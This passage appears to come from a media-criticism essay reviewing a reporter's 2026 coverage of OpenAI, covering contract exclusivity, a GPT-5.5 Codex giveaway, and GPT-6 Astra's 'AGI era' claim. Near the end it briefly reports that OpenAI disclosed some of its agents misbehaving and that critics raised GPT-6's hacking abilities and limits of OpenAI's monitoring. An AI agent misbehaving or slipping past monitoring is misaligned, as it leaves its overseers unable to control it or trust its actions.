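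Everyone quoted in the story spoke for Amazon, OpenAI or Microsoft. Dresser said Codex had grown from 3 million to 4 million weekly users in two weeks. Liguori said AI tools had made him 10 to 20 times more productive. Nuñez used that figure twice without asking how Liguori had measured it. Amazon named large customers for a different new product, but the story quotes none of them. Much of the article covers Amazon's own office, hiring and supply-chain software.

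The headline's claim that "exclusivity no longer applies" only partly fits Nuñez's own reporting. Microsoft had lost its exclusivity, but he noted in both stories that OpenAI had promised AWS exclusive rights connected with Frontier.

This story does not discuss OpenAI's mission or its nonprofit. It uses "governance" several times, always to mean a company's controls over its software. Nuñez did mention that Altman had sent a recorded message because he was in court across the bay in Oakland, where Elon Musk was suing OpenAI. But Nuñez did not explain that Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying the charitable purpose they had founded it for. One sentence would have been enough to tell technology buyers that their new supplier's structure was at issue in a trial that week.

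### The GPT-5.5 party

A week later Nuñez wrote a much lighter piece, *OpenAI turns its sold-out GPT-5.5 party into a monthlong Codex giveaway*. More than 8,000 developers had applied to attend a party for the new model on 5 May. OpenAI emailed them to say it had raised the Codex usage limits on their personal accounts tenfold until 5 June.

The main source was the email, which VentureBeat "obtained". That word makes the email sound more secret than it was, since thousands of people had received it and Altman had hinted at the gift on X. It was still a good source for what OpenAI was offering, and recipients confirmed it publicly. Nuñez also asked whether the increase would add to the higher limits that customers paying $200 a month already had, which the email didn't cover. OpenAI did not immediately respond. He reported that, according to one user, OpenAI's support staff had said the higher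 of the two limits would apply, and he made clear that this was second-hand.

Nuñez was sceptical of the promotion. He described it as a subsidy meant to make developers dependent on Codex, so that some would pay for a higher limit in June. This was a plausible inference on his part. Altman had said that GPT-5.5 planned the party itself and called this "weird emergent behavior". Nuñez observed that the anecdote also served as a product demonstration.

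The rest of the article compared OpenAI's business with Anthropic's. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that Anthropic had taken 31.4% of worldwide revenue from language models in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI 29%, even though OpenAI had almost seven times as many users. Nuñez took his estimates of large companies' spending from Menlo Ventures and disclosed that the firm had invested in Anthropic. He also disclosed that he was going to both OpenAI's party and an Anthropic reception that evening. He slightly misdated one announcement, writing on 5 May that Anthropic had announced $30 billion in annualised revenue "earlier this month", though VentureBeat had already carried the figure in his April story on Anthropic's design tool.

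Nuñez reported OpenAI's claims that GPT-5.5 was more capable than GPT-5.4 and needed fewer tokens for a task. He reported nothing about the model's safety tests. That omission is easier to excuse in a story about a party than in a launch report, but no GPT-5.5 launch report with his byline is known.

### GPT-6 and the misbehaving agents

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether this model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quoted Brockman from VentureBeat's report on the launch. Nothing identifies the author of that report as Nuñez. He could have written it, but he had left VentureBeat by 4 September,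 which makes that less likely.

Brockman's remark gives new importance to the clause that Nuñez had written about in April. Under the October 2025 contract, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have gone to the expert panel, and billions of dollars would have depended on the panel's answer. By September, Brockman, OpenAI's president, could announce an "AGI era" without calling into question any of the published terms with Microsoft. TechRepublic found reasons to doubt the label, including the absence of results from one of OpenAI's own tests of economically useful work, an important gap because OpenAI defines AGI by performance at such work. TechRepublic also raised the model's hacking abilities and the limits of OpenAI's monitoring.

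OpenAI disclosed during 2026 that some of its agents had misbehaved. No story on those disclosures has a confirmed Nuñez byline either, though he may have written one between May and his departure. He did write about the risks of agents that spring, in stories about other companies' products. One covered Agent 365, Microsoft software that lets a business watch and restrict the agents its staff use. The story's headline called unapproved AI "an enterprise threat". Another covered agents from the company Writer that act without waiting for a prompt. Nuñez wrote that the question of how much autonomy businesses would give them "remains deeply unresolved".
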